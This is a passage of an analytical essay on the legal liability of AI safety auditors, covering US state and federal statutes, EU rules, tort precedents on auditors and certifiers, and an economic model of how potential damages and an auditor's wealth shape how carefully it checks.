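The amendments of 25 August 2026 also struck a sentence in earlier drafts that said an auditor "shall not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in an audit report". They added a broader duty to exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", and kept an older duty to follow widely recognised industry standards, which applies only where appropriate standards exist. An auditor that lied would almost certainly breach the duty of objective judgment, but the agency would have to argue from that general duty instead of a specific ban.

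The agency may investigate a reported violation. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 sets no fines or damages, so the attorney general would need another law to sue under. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. The agency still has to work out how this applies to a wrong report. If issuing a correction counts as a cure, an auditor could keep its registration even when someone else discovered that its clean report was false.

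The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, and complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy. That board also regulates the rest of an accounting firm's practice, so the firm could have more at stake than a small AI auditor.

### What a clean report is worth in a Californian court

SB 813 became law on the same day as AB 1405. It allows California's Government Operations Agency to designate some AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), based on their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must develop its application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. Connecticut has a pilot programme for the same kind of organisation.

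CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the final law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Legislators removed misrepresentation as an express offence from AB 1405. SB 813 does address it expressly, but the only penalty is the loss of a designation that no auditor needs in order to work.

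SB 813 changed most in what it offered to developers. The drafts concerned lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system, and each gave a certificate a different effect:

1. In the first AI version, certification was an *affirmative defence*. If Tarn could show that an approved body had certified its model at the time of the injury, Tarn would have a defence to liability.
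2. An amended version created a *rebuttable presumption* that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The court would start from that assumption, and the injured person would have to disprove it.
3. By the hearing in July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed no such protection in its summary of the bill.
4. Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

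These changes affect how much Tarn would pay for a clean report and what kind of auditor it would look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injured person would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a $50 million claim if there were no certificate, so Tarn's expected loss is $20 million. A complete defence would save Tarn all of that. A presumption that cut the chance of losing to 25 per cent would save $7.5 million, and mere evidence of an audit that cut it to 36 per cent would save $2 million.

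Under the first version, Tarn would have had good reason to seek the most lenient approved certifier, since a sloppy certificate would have worked as well as a careful one. The victim could have pursued only the certifier, if the law allowed it. Under the final version, a jury can hear what the auditor did, so a report by an auditor that never opened the filter logs may help Tarn very little. A careful audit should help more, although the difference may be too small to outweigh the convenience of a lenient one.

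The final clause applies to lawsuits over the defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system. A hospital that used Tarn's model could cite an audit in its defence, and an injured patient could presumably cite one that found problems. The clause doesn't create claims against auditors or protect auditors from them.

### The federal bill would revoke licences but block most lawsuits

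The 22 July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require two different examinations.

The first is an annual compliance audit, whose wording closely follows the Illinois law. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer could do it. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety framework, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaching its duties, but the bill sets no penalty for the auditor.

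The second examination is for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Later events can rarely prove this kind of judgment about acceptable risk wrong. Under a June discussion draft, the licensed IVOs would also have checked compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

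An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it before the government saw it. The developer could redact the public copy. The IVO's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and left out no material information. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report the change.

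The bill forbids an IVO to make a material misrepresentation or omission knowingly. The clause that sets fines, however, covers only developers. (An IVO that lied to the department might also commit a crime under the general federal law on false statements to the government.)

The main risk to an IVO would be losing its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if it found that models the IVO had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep it only by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the models failed because the developer did not carry out the remedy. How carefully the IVO worked is not part of that test. This is close to strict liability, except that the penalty is loss of the licence instead of money, so an IVO that Tarn had deceived with forged logs could lose its business.

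An IVO could protect itself by reporting every weakness it could think of and recommending a remedy for each. Some of these warnings would be false alarms, and officials reading a list of 80 deficiencies might overlook the three that mattered. An IVO that missed something important might still keep its licence for years, because the department would first have to establish that the model's risk had been unacceptable.

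A licensed IVO would be immune, under both federal and state law, from claims for losses that result if a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materializes. The bill defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Carelessness would never meet that definition, which requires the wrongdoer to have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely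 to outweigh benefit. An IVO that acted consistently with its duties and the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

An injured person would also have trouble proving a case that did qualify. The standard of proof would be "clear and convincing evidence", which is higher than in most civil lawsuits. The plaintiff could not demand the IVO's files until the court had ruled on a motion to dismiss or the IVO had passed up the chance to file one. Any record of a suppressed finding would be in those files, and the bill also exempts the reports and supporting materials that the department holds from freedom-of-information requests. The plaintiff would therefore have to make a plausible accusation of deliberate wrongdoing before seeing most of the evidence for it.

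Strangely, the immunity would protect an IVO better against the largest losses than against much smaller ones. If a model helped a hacker cause $2 billion of damage to power stations without hurting anyone, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had known of the danger and lied about it. If a smaller accident killed ten people, the immunity would apparently not apply, because the accident would fall below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. The immunity also would not clearly cover a claim by an investor who lost money when the truth about a disclosure came out, because such a loss can occur without a catastrophe.

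A practical argument for limiting damages is that few specialist evaluators are likely to have nearly enough money to pay a $1 billion claim. Such a claim would be about fourteen times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026. But the bill protects an IVO with billions in assets as fully as a small nonprofit, and it requires neither to carry insurance in exchange.

Illinois can let developers comply with its law by following a federal law that has equivalent or stricter requirements, including third-party audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and Illinois accepted it as equivalent, developers could use the federal audits instead. The federal immunity would bar catastrophe claims under state law whether or not Illinois accepted the Act.

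### The European Union fines and insures some auditors

The EU's AI Act relies on *notified bodies* to assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices. Notified bodies are organisations that national authorities approve to check certain products before sale. Authorities can suspend or withdraw a body's approval. They can also fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching specified duties, including the duty to verify, using the proper procedure, that a system conforms to the Act.

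A notified body must also carry appropriate liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. The insurance makes it more likely that a successful claimant gets paid. Other law, mostly national, determines when a notified body owes a victim damages, because the AI Act does not.

Notified bodies do not check developers' claims about general-purpose models like Tarn's. For the most capable of these models, the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for the gravest risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The Code does not require these evaluators to carry insurance and sets no penalty for getting a result wrong. Signatories also promise, within limits, not to retaliate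 against outside evaluators for testing their released models and publishing what they find. This promise protects evaluators who report bad news, but it does not help people who relied on a mistaken favourable result.

### The rules side by side

The last column covers only what each law itself does to the auditor. An auditor could still face a lawsuit under ordinary law, except where the federal bill would grant immunity.

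| Law | Who must have an audit | What the auditor reports | Who faces a penalty for a false statement | What happens to an auditor who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Substantial compliance, deviations and internal controls; lead auditor certifies the results | The developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty |
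| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Results, remedies and limitations; auditor signs that it followed the law | The law sets no fine | Possible removal from the register and referral, if the auditor broke a rule |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVO reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding | The law sets no fine | Possible loss of IVO designation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Substantial compliance with the developer's own framework; lead auditor certifies the results | The developer: up to $1 million a day | No penalty |
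| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO assessment | Very large frontier developers, at least every six months | Whether safeguards are adequate; lead partner certifies accuracy | The developer: up to $1 million a day; the ban on IVO misrepresentation carries no fine | Loss of licence; immunity from catastrophe claims, except for death or serious injury through wilful misconduct |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Providers of some high-risk systems | Whether the system conforms to the Act | The provider, for misleading a notified body | Fines if it breached specified duties; possible loss of approval; compulsory insurance in most cases |
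| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Results of tests for the gravest risks | The developer, if it also breaches the AI Act | No penalty |

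## Who can sue over a wrong audit report or safety certificate?

Where AI laws do not settle an auditor's liability, ordinary law decides who can claim damages. Courts let far fewer people sue over lost money than over bodily injury, mainly because one wrong report can cost any number of readers money.

Suppose Tarn's auditor confirmed both of Tarn's sentences without checking the platform Tarn's contractors use, where the filters were off. An investor puts $20 million into Tarn and loses half of it when the gap becomes public. A hospital that bought the model has to spend $3 million replacing it. A contractor uses the unfiltered model to help make a pathogen, and a stranger falls seriously ill. Tarn could also sue, since an auditor owes its own client reasonable care, but developers will rarely complain about a report in their favour.

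### Money lost by relying on a report

The leading American case concerned a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co. In 1924 its accountants certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, although the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the accountants apparently never checked the entry against the other records. They gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certificate without being told who would see them. A finance company called Ultramares saw one, lent Stern money and lost it. A jury awarded Ultramares about $188,000.

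In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, agreed that the jury could find the audit careless but rejected the award. He feared that accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If 400 hospitals relied on Tarn's audit and each lost $3 million, their losses would total $1.2 billion, while the auditor might have charged a few hundred thousand dollars for the report.

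Cardozo contrasted the accountants with public weighers whom a seller had asked to weigh some beans and give the buyer a copy of the result. The purpose of that job was to inform the buyer, so the weighers were liable when the weight was wrong.

Cardozo also ordered a new trial on Ultramares's claim for fraud. The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. They said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 behind the fictitious entry. Cardozo held that anyone who states a fact as true to their own knowledge is liable for fraud if it is false, even if they believed it. On this reasoning, Tarn's auditor would take a much bigger risk by writing "we confirmed that the filters were running on every platform" than by writing "in our opinion, the disclosure is fair".

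New York's courts later relaxed the rule a little. Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), an outsider can sue a careless accountant if:

- the accountant knew that the client would use the report for a particular purpose;
- the accountant knew that a particular party was meant to rely on it for that purpose;
- the accountant did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the reliance.

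New York's near-privity rule requires a relationship close to a contract between the accountant and the person relying on the report. The accountant must know who will rely on the report and why, and must also have done something that links them to that person. In the New York case, the court allowed a claim by a lender that had dealt with the accountants directly and often, but rejected one by a lender that had no such contact. Lucas (1992), in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, points out that the court never explained why it required the linking conduct when the accountant already knew who would rely on the report and why.

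Most American courts that have considered the question prefer section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under section 552, a person or firm that carelessly supplies false information for business use is liable to the limited group of people it means to guide, or knows its client means to guide, in a particular transaction or one much like it. If a client says it wants the audit to get a $50,000 loan, the auditor may be liable to the bank that lends the money, even if the auditor did not know which bank that would be. But an auditor that prepares an ordinary annual report for no stated purpose is not liable to a bank that later relies on it. The rule treats the two cases differently because an auditor that knows about the loan also knows roughly how much it could have to pay, so it can do more work, charge more or refuse the job.

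In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's highest court went further and made auditors liable to anyone who received the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose, if the auditors should reasonably have foreseen it. The court expected auditors to check more thoroughly and pass the extra costs on to their clients. Few other courts adopted the rule. An opinion reprinted in the casebook extract *Economic Harm* calls it "generally disfavored", and New Jersey's legislature replaced it in 1995 with something close to New York's rule.

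California, where several of the leading AI developers are based, adopted section 552 in *Bily*. The case arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer. Its auditor, Arthur Young, had approved accounts showing a $69,000 profit for 1982, while the investors' expert calculated a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling Osborne's board about weaknesses in the company's controls, but his superiors did not tell the board. A jury found Arthur Young negligent and awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

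The California Supreme Court reversed the award. Chief Justice Lucas held that only a client can sue an auditor simply for doing careless work. Outsiders whom the auditor meant to influence in a specific transaction can sue over a careless misstatement in the report, and a wider group of foreseeable readers can sue for fraud. He gave three main reasons. The auditor might have to pay far more than its fault deserves, because the client that wrote the false accounts has usually gone bankrupt. Investors and lenders are mostly sophisticated and can protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own audit. And the court had seen no data showing that wider liability would make audits more accurate.

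The self-protection argument is weaker for AI. A hospital could perhaps make Tarn promise in their contract that the filters were running, but it could hardly commission its own audit, since Tarn would then have to open its internal logs to every customer's auditor. California's courts have also been more generous to buyers in a weaker position. In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), the California Supreme Court allowed a homeowners' association to sue architects over allegedly unsafe homes, although the architects had not made the final building decisions. But the architects had designed the homes, while Tarn's auditor, like Arthur Young, only checked somebody else's statement.

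English law reaches much the same result as section 552. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in an electrical firm and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit where there should have been a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed it no duty of care. A duty arises only if the harm is foreseeable, the relationship between the parties is close enough, and imposing a duty is fair, just and reasonable. For a wrong statement, the auditor must usually have known that the claimant, or a group the claimant belonged to, would very likely rely on the statement for a particular kind of transaction. Parliament required company audits so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

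Suppose Tarn told its auditor that it would show the report to a few funds in a $200 million funding round, and that it would also publish the report on its website. The investor is one of the funds, while the hospital downloaded the report. If both can prove that the auditor was careless and that they relied on its report, the rules would probably apply as follows:

| Rule | Investor | Hospital |
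|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | Only if the auditor dealt with the investor in some way | No |
| Section 552 (California and many other states) | Yes | No, unless the auditor knew that the report was meant for customers like the hospital |
| Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Yes | Yes, because it got the report from Tarn for a business purpose |
| *Caparo* (England) | Yes, if the auditor knew that the investor was very likely to rely on the report | No |

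The hospital could improve its position under every rule by getting the auditor to write it a letter about this purchase, although the auditor might refuse or charge for the extra risk. The stranger cannot use any of these rules, because someone who has never heard of a report cannot have relied on it.

The hospital might also argue that an audit required by the Illinois law falls under another clause of Section 552. That clause makes people with a public duty to supply information liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect, in the kinds of transaction in which it is meant to protect them. The auditor would reply that Illinois puts the duty on Tarn, and that legislators were trying to prevent catastrophes, not to save hospitals the cost of replacing software. The auditor would probably win that argument, at least where nobody was hurt.

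### Injuries after a careless check

The opinion in *Economic Harm* separates professionals' duties over personal injury, where ordinary negligence principles apply, from their duties over lost money. The main American rule for a careless safety check is section 324A of the Restatement. It covers anyone who undertakes a service for somebody else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If that person is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the third party can claim damages in any of three situations:

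1. The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
2. The person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party.
3. The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

The stranger might struggle to meet the first condition, since the filters were already off when the auditor arrived. The second would fit only if Tarn had handed its own safety checks over to the auditor. The third looks more promising. If Tarn skipped its own check of the contractor platform because the auditor was supposed to cover it, Tarn relied on the audit, and it doesn't matter that the stranger had never heard of the audit.

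The stranger would still have to prove that a careful auditor would have found the gap, that Tarn would then have closed it in time, and that the filters would have stopped the contractor. The investor and the hospital cannot recover their losses under section 324A, because it covers only physical harm to people or property.

American courts have applied similar reasoning to organisations that test or endorse products. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine that assured readers it had satisfied itself that products with the seal were good. A Californian appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation but refused to impose strict liability, which might have made the publisher pay for one badly made pair even if it had properly examined the design. By the same logic, an auditor that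 carefully tested one version of Tarn's model should not be liable merely because Tarn released a different one.

People injured by a product have sued the laboratory that approved it. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher proceed with his claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. New Jersey's highest court held in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) that an association that set standards for blood banks and inspected them owed a duty of care to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. These cases are the closest American precedents for the stranger's claim, though neither involved a criminal who misused the product. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its immunity would block most such claims against a licensed IVO after a catastrophe.

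### The PIP breast implants

The largest dispute over a safety certificate concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland was its European certifier, acting as a notified body. About 300,000 women in 65 countries may have received the implants, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017).

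TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval several times. In 2004 it also certified the design of the implants. TÜV checked PIP's procedures and documents, including those of its purchasing department, but TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) says that TÜV never tested the implants themselves and that EU rules did not require it to. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was using a different gel from the approved one. PIP went into liquidation the same month, which left TÜV as the obvious defendant with money to pay damages.

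A German woman sued TÜV for €40,000, and her case reached the EU Court of Justice. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to determine when a notified body that fails in this duty owes patients damages.

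German courts found that TÜV had done what the rules required. According to TÜV, they had dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions by November 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. But in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could be liable if it breached rules meant to protect patients, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court to examine the facts. TÜV says the last German claim failed in 2023.

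French courts found a warning sign in PIP's purchasing records. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had hidden its purchases of the unapproved gel but had not falsified its records of buying the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The court agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

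TÜV argued that spotting the mismatch would have required a complex reconciliation of orders, stocks and production, which it had no reason to attempt without an earlier warning. Both countries' courts applied the same EU rule, but they differed largely on whether numbers that auditors could have compared, but didn't, counted as a warning sign. Tarn's auditor could face the same question if it had seen a bill for ten million contractor chats and a filter log that recorded none of them.

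The French cases have been slow and complicated. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), the commercial court in Toulon first held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court overturned that judgment, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's decision. In a separate group of claims, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted 13,456 women's claims but rejected 6,205 others because the women's documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV certified. Someone injured with the help of an AI model could similarly struggle to prove which version was involved.

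In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been careless. But it cancelled the order for TÜV to pay for everything since April 2001, because PIP's fraud began only in late 2002 and the audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. In a companion case the Cour de cassation (2023) rejected a ruling that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the open questions went to the appeal court in Lyon, and that criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

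In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, most of them British, final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, the Spanish news agency EFE reported. Earlier French payments had been advances. The women's lawyer expected further decisions over the next two years.

French law could also help Tarn's hospital. France has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes a loss must pay for it, without the American limits on claims over lost money. Companies that had distributed PIP's implants sued TÜV alongside the patients, and the Aix court held TÜV liable to them too, although the 2023 ruling reopened the question of how much TÜV owed.

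### When a prospectus cites the audit

American securities law gives some investors a much stronger claim. A company that sells shares to the public normally files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if the registration statement contains a materially untrue or misleading statement. They can sue the accountants, engineers, appraisers and other professionals who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of the filing, or a report used in connection with it. These experts are liable only for the parts attributed to them.

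The buyer generally does not have to prove that the expert was careless, or that they read the report. The expert has to prove *due diligence*, meaning that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that its statement was true and not misleading. An auditor that had never looked at the contractor platform would find this hard to prove. As Lucas observes, section 11 also limits the damages to what buyers lost and to the size of the offering, so an expert can estimate its exposure in advance. (Whether this makes financial auditors more accurate is a separate, empirical question.)

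An AI safety audit could fall under section 11 if Tarn went public, attributed a statement about its safeguards to the auditor, and filed the auditor's written consent. The auditor might argue that AI auditing is not yet a profession that "gives authority" to a statement, but that would be awkward after agreeing to be named as an expert. Refusing consent would protect the auditor better. Tarn could then say in its own name that the safeguards were in force and that it had considered outside reviews, and Tarn, not the auditor, would be liable for that statement.

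Liability would also depend on whether the auditor stated an opinion or a fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker reached it. An auditor that wrote "we believe the risk is low" would therefore be less likely to be liable than one that wrote "the filters were running", unless the first auditor didn't disclose that it had looked at only one platform.

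The investor in Tarn's private funding round could not sue under Section 11, because private rounds involve no registration statement. That investor could sue under the general federal ban on securities fraud, but would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness. The hospital and the stranger bought no shares, so neither could sue under securities law.

### Disclaimers and caps

An auditor can limit who can sue by stating who the report is for. Under section 552, an auditor that agreed to prepare a report for one named bank is not liable to other lenders who see it. In England, the House of Lords held in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963) that a bank was not liable for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". English law now requires such disclaimers to be reasonable, and they cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

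A disclaimer such as "only Tarn may rely on this report" would probably defeat the hospital's claim. It might also defeat the investor's, unless the auditor had told the investor something different. The disclaimer would be less convincing if the auditor knew Tarn had commissioned the report to win over investors. It should matter much less to the stranger's claim, because the stranger never saw it or agreed to it.

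Tarn and its auditor might agree in their contract that the auditor will never owe Tarn more than the auditor's fee, but this cap does not bind the hospital, the investor or the stranger, who did not sign the contract. Tarn might also promise to reimburse the auditor for outsiders' claims, though that promise would be worth little if Tarn went bankrupt. Courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that excuse fraud, and investors cannot waive their rights under section 11 in advance. Some countries also cap auditors' liability by statute.

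No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI safety auditor owes damages for a wrong report. NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, left open in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) whether AI auditors should be liable "not only as service providers to clients, but also as public fiduciaries". The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, had told the agency that making auditors absolutely liable would wrongly assume they can audit for novel risks. It preferred that developers, the companies that deploy their models, and auditors share liability.

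The first court to hear such a case would also have to decide what a careful AI auditor does. The investors' expert in *Bily* listed more than 40 deficiencies in Arthur Young's work. He could compare that work with detailed professional standards, which one common guide summarised in more than 1,000 pages. An expert witness against Tarn's auditor would have little comparable guidance to cite, and many of the people qualified to testify would work for other AI auditors.

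## Why would bearing the loss make an auditor check more carefully?

When the California Supreme Court limited auditors' liability in *Bily*, it had seen no data showing that wider liability would make audits more accurate. Economists have a theoretical reason to expect it, because an auditor that skimps saves its own money and risks other people's. It should skimp less if it has to pay for their losses. But the auditor also loses money when it reports a fault and the client leaves. Damages therefore have to outweigh both the lost business and the cost of the work, and a simple model shows roughly how large they would have to be.

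### A model of one audit

Tarn's auditor has to decide how much to spend on checking the disclosure, and what to write if it finds a fault. Suppose that:

- Tarn's disclosure is materially false with probability *p*.
- The auditor spends *x* on checking. If there is a fault, it finds it with probability *d(x)*, which rises with *x*, but more and more slowly.
- A false clean report leads to harm worth *D* with probability *h*.
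- If the harm happens, the auditor has to pay damages with probability *q*. It cannot pay more than its wealth, *W*, so it pays the smaller of *D* and *W*, written min(*D*, *W*).
- If the auditor reports a fault, Tarn drops it with probability *s*, which costs it future fees worth *F*.

It is easiest to start at the end. An auditor that has found a fault loses *sF* on average by reporting it and *hq*·min(*D*, *W*) by hiding it. It therefore reports the fault only if

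*hq*·min(*D*, *W*) > *sF*

An auditor that would report a fault can then work out how hard to look. Its expected cost is the money it spends on checking, plus the fees it may lose if it finds a fault, plus the damages it may owe if it misses one:

*x* + *p*·*d(x)*·*sF* + *p*·[1 − *d(x)*]·*hq*·min(*D*, *W*)

Each extra dollar of checking raises the chance of finding a fault by *d′(x)*. The auditor keeps spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar:

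*p*·*d′(x)*·[*hq*·min(*D*, *W*) − *sF*] = 1

If the expression in square brackets is negative, the auditor would hide any fault it found, so it has no reason to spend anything on looking.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one disclosure in ten is false. A false clean report leads to $1 billion of harm 5 per cent of the time, and the auditor has to pay in 40 per cent of those cases. An auditor that reports against Tarn has a 50 per cent chance of losing $5 million in future fees. Let *d(x)* = 1 − exp(−*x*/$0.2m), so the first $0.2 million of checking finds 63 per cent of faults and the next $0.2 million finds 63 per cent of the rest.

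An auditor worth $50 million expects to lose $1 million by hiding a fault (0.05 × 0.4 × $50m) and $2.5 million by reporting it (0.5 × $5m), so it neither looks for faults nor reports them. An auditor worth $500 million expects to lose $10 million by hiding a fault and the same $2.5 million by reporting it, so it saves $7.5 million on average by finding and reporting one. It therefore spends about $0.26 million on checking and finds 73 per cent of faults.

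Society would benefit from more checking than that. If an adverse report always prevents the harm, each fault found saves $50 million on average (0.05 × $1bn). The fees that the auditor loses are not a loss to society, because another auditor earns them. The best amount to spend on checking is then about $0.64 million, which finds 96 per cent of faults.

| Auditor's wealth | Expected damages for hiding or missing a fault | Spending on checks | Faults found | Expected harm that remains |
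|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $1m | Nothing | None | $5m |
| $150m | $3m | Nothing | None | $5m |
| $500m | $10m | $0.26m | 73% | $1.3m |
| $1bn | $20m | $0.43m | 89% | $0.6m |
| Best for society | – | $0.64m | 96% | $0.2m |

With these numbers, an auditor will report a fault it knows about only if it is worth more than $125 million, and will pay to look for one only if it is worth more than $225 million. The auditor worth $150 million would therefore report a fault that a whistleblower brought to it, but would not pay to look for one.

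Even the auditor that could pay the full $1 billion checks too little, because it avoids paying 60 per cent of the time and still worries about losing Tarn as a client. A court would have to award about $2.6 billion, far more than the harm, to make an auditor check as carefully as would be best for society.

In the model, the auditor cares only about its average profit, never mistakes a true claim for a false one, and has no reputation to lose with other clients. Two further assumptions are that a court is as likely to penalise a missed fault as a hidden one, and that nothing the auditor does affects how careful Tarn is. Economists and lawyers disagree mostly about what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

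The model also assumes that Tarn or its customers act on an adverse report, which makes the auditor a gatekeeper. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) introduced the term "gatekeeper liability" for such cases. If Tarn released its AI model anyway half the time, and nobody else heeded the warning, the best amount to spend on checking would fall to about $0.5 million. If Tarn always released it, all the money spent on the audit would be wasted.

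Some faults are too expensive to look for. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), gives the example of Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and creating a second set of books. He argues that money spent on detecting that fraud, or on establishing who should have detected it, would have done society very little good. In the Tarn example, if the same chance of finding a fault cost 25 times as much, the best amount to spend would be zero.

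### Auditors with too little to lose

An auditor is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. A penalty larger than someone's assets deters them no more than losing those assets would. *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) cites a 1986 article by the economist Steven Shavell for this point. If the harm in the Tarn example were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, neither the $50 million auditor nor the $500 million auditor would check more carefully. Liability is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the catastrophes that AI safety disclosures are mostly about.

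A judgment-proof auditor can also charge less. The $500 million auditor breaks even at a fee of about $0.71 million, which covers its checks, the clients it may lose and the damages it may owe. The $50 million auditor needs just $0.1 million. If Tarn wants only a signature, it will hire the cheaper one.

Customers and investors might push Tarn towards the richer auditor if they looked at auditors' finances. In the model in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993), the audit fee depends on the value of the information in the audit and of a possible claim against the auditor if the audit turns out to have been substandard. A clean report from the $50 million auditor contains no information, since the auditor did not check anything, but the chance of collecting damages from that auditor is worth $0.1 million on average. The $500 million auditor provides information,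 plus a potential claim worth about $0.27 million. This claim is smaller than one might expect because the richer auditor makes fewer mistakes.

An auditor can also choose to have less at stake. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) considers what happens when auditors who used to face unlimited liability are allowed to incorporate. The wealthiest auditors incorporate and take wealth out of the corporation, and their profits rise. The least wealthy leave the market or earn less than before. Similarly, a large consulting firm might do its AI audits through a subsidiary with few assets, unless its clients or the law required a guarantee from the parent.

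Insurance gives victims more to collect, but Partnoy points out that liability would no longer deter gatekeepers who could insure against all of it. Tarn's auditor would behave like an auditor with no wealth if it paid the same premium however carefully it worked and the insurer paid every claim.

Preventing Tarn from dropping its auditor (*s* = 0) would help only a little. The $50 million auditor would then report any fault it happened to find. But it still would not look for faults, because the first dollar it spent on looking would save it only 50 cents in expected damages.

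### Paying for every error or only for carelessness

The auditor in the model faces strict liability. Under negligence, it would pay only if it hid a fault or did less checking than the law required. If an auditor cannot pay damages in full, strict liability may lead it to check less than negligence would.

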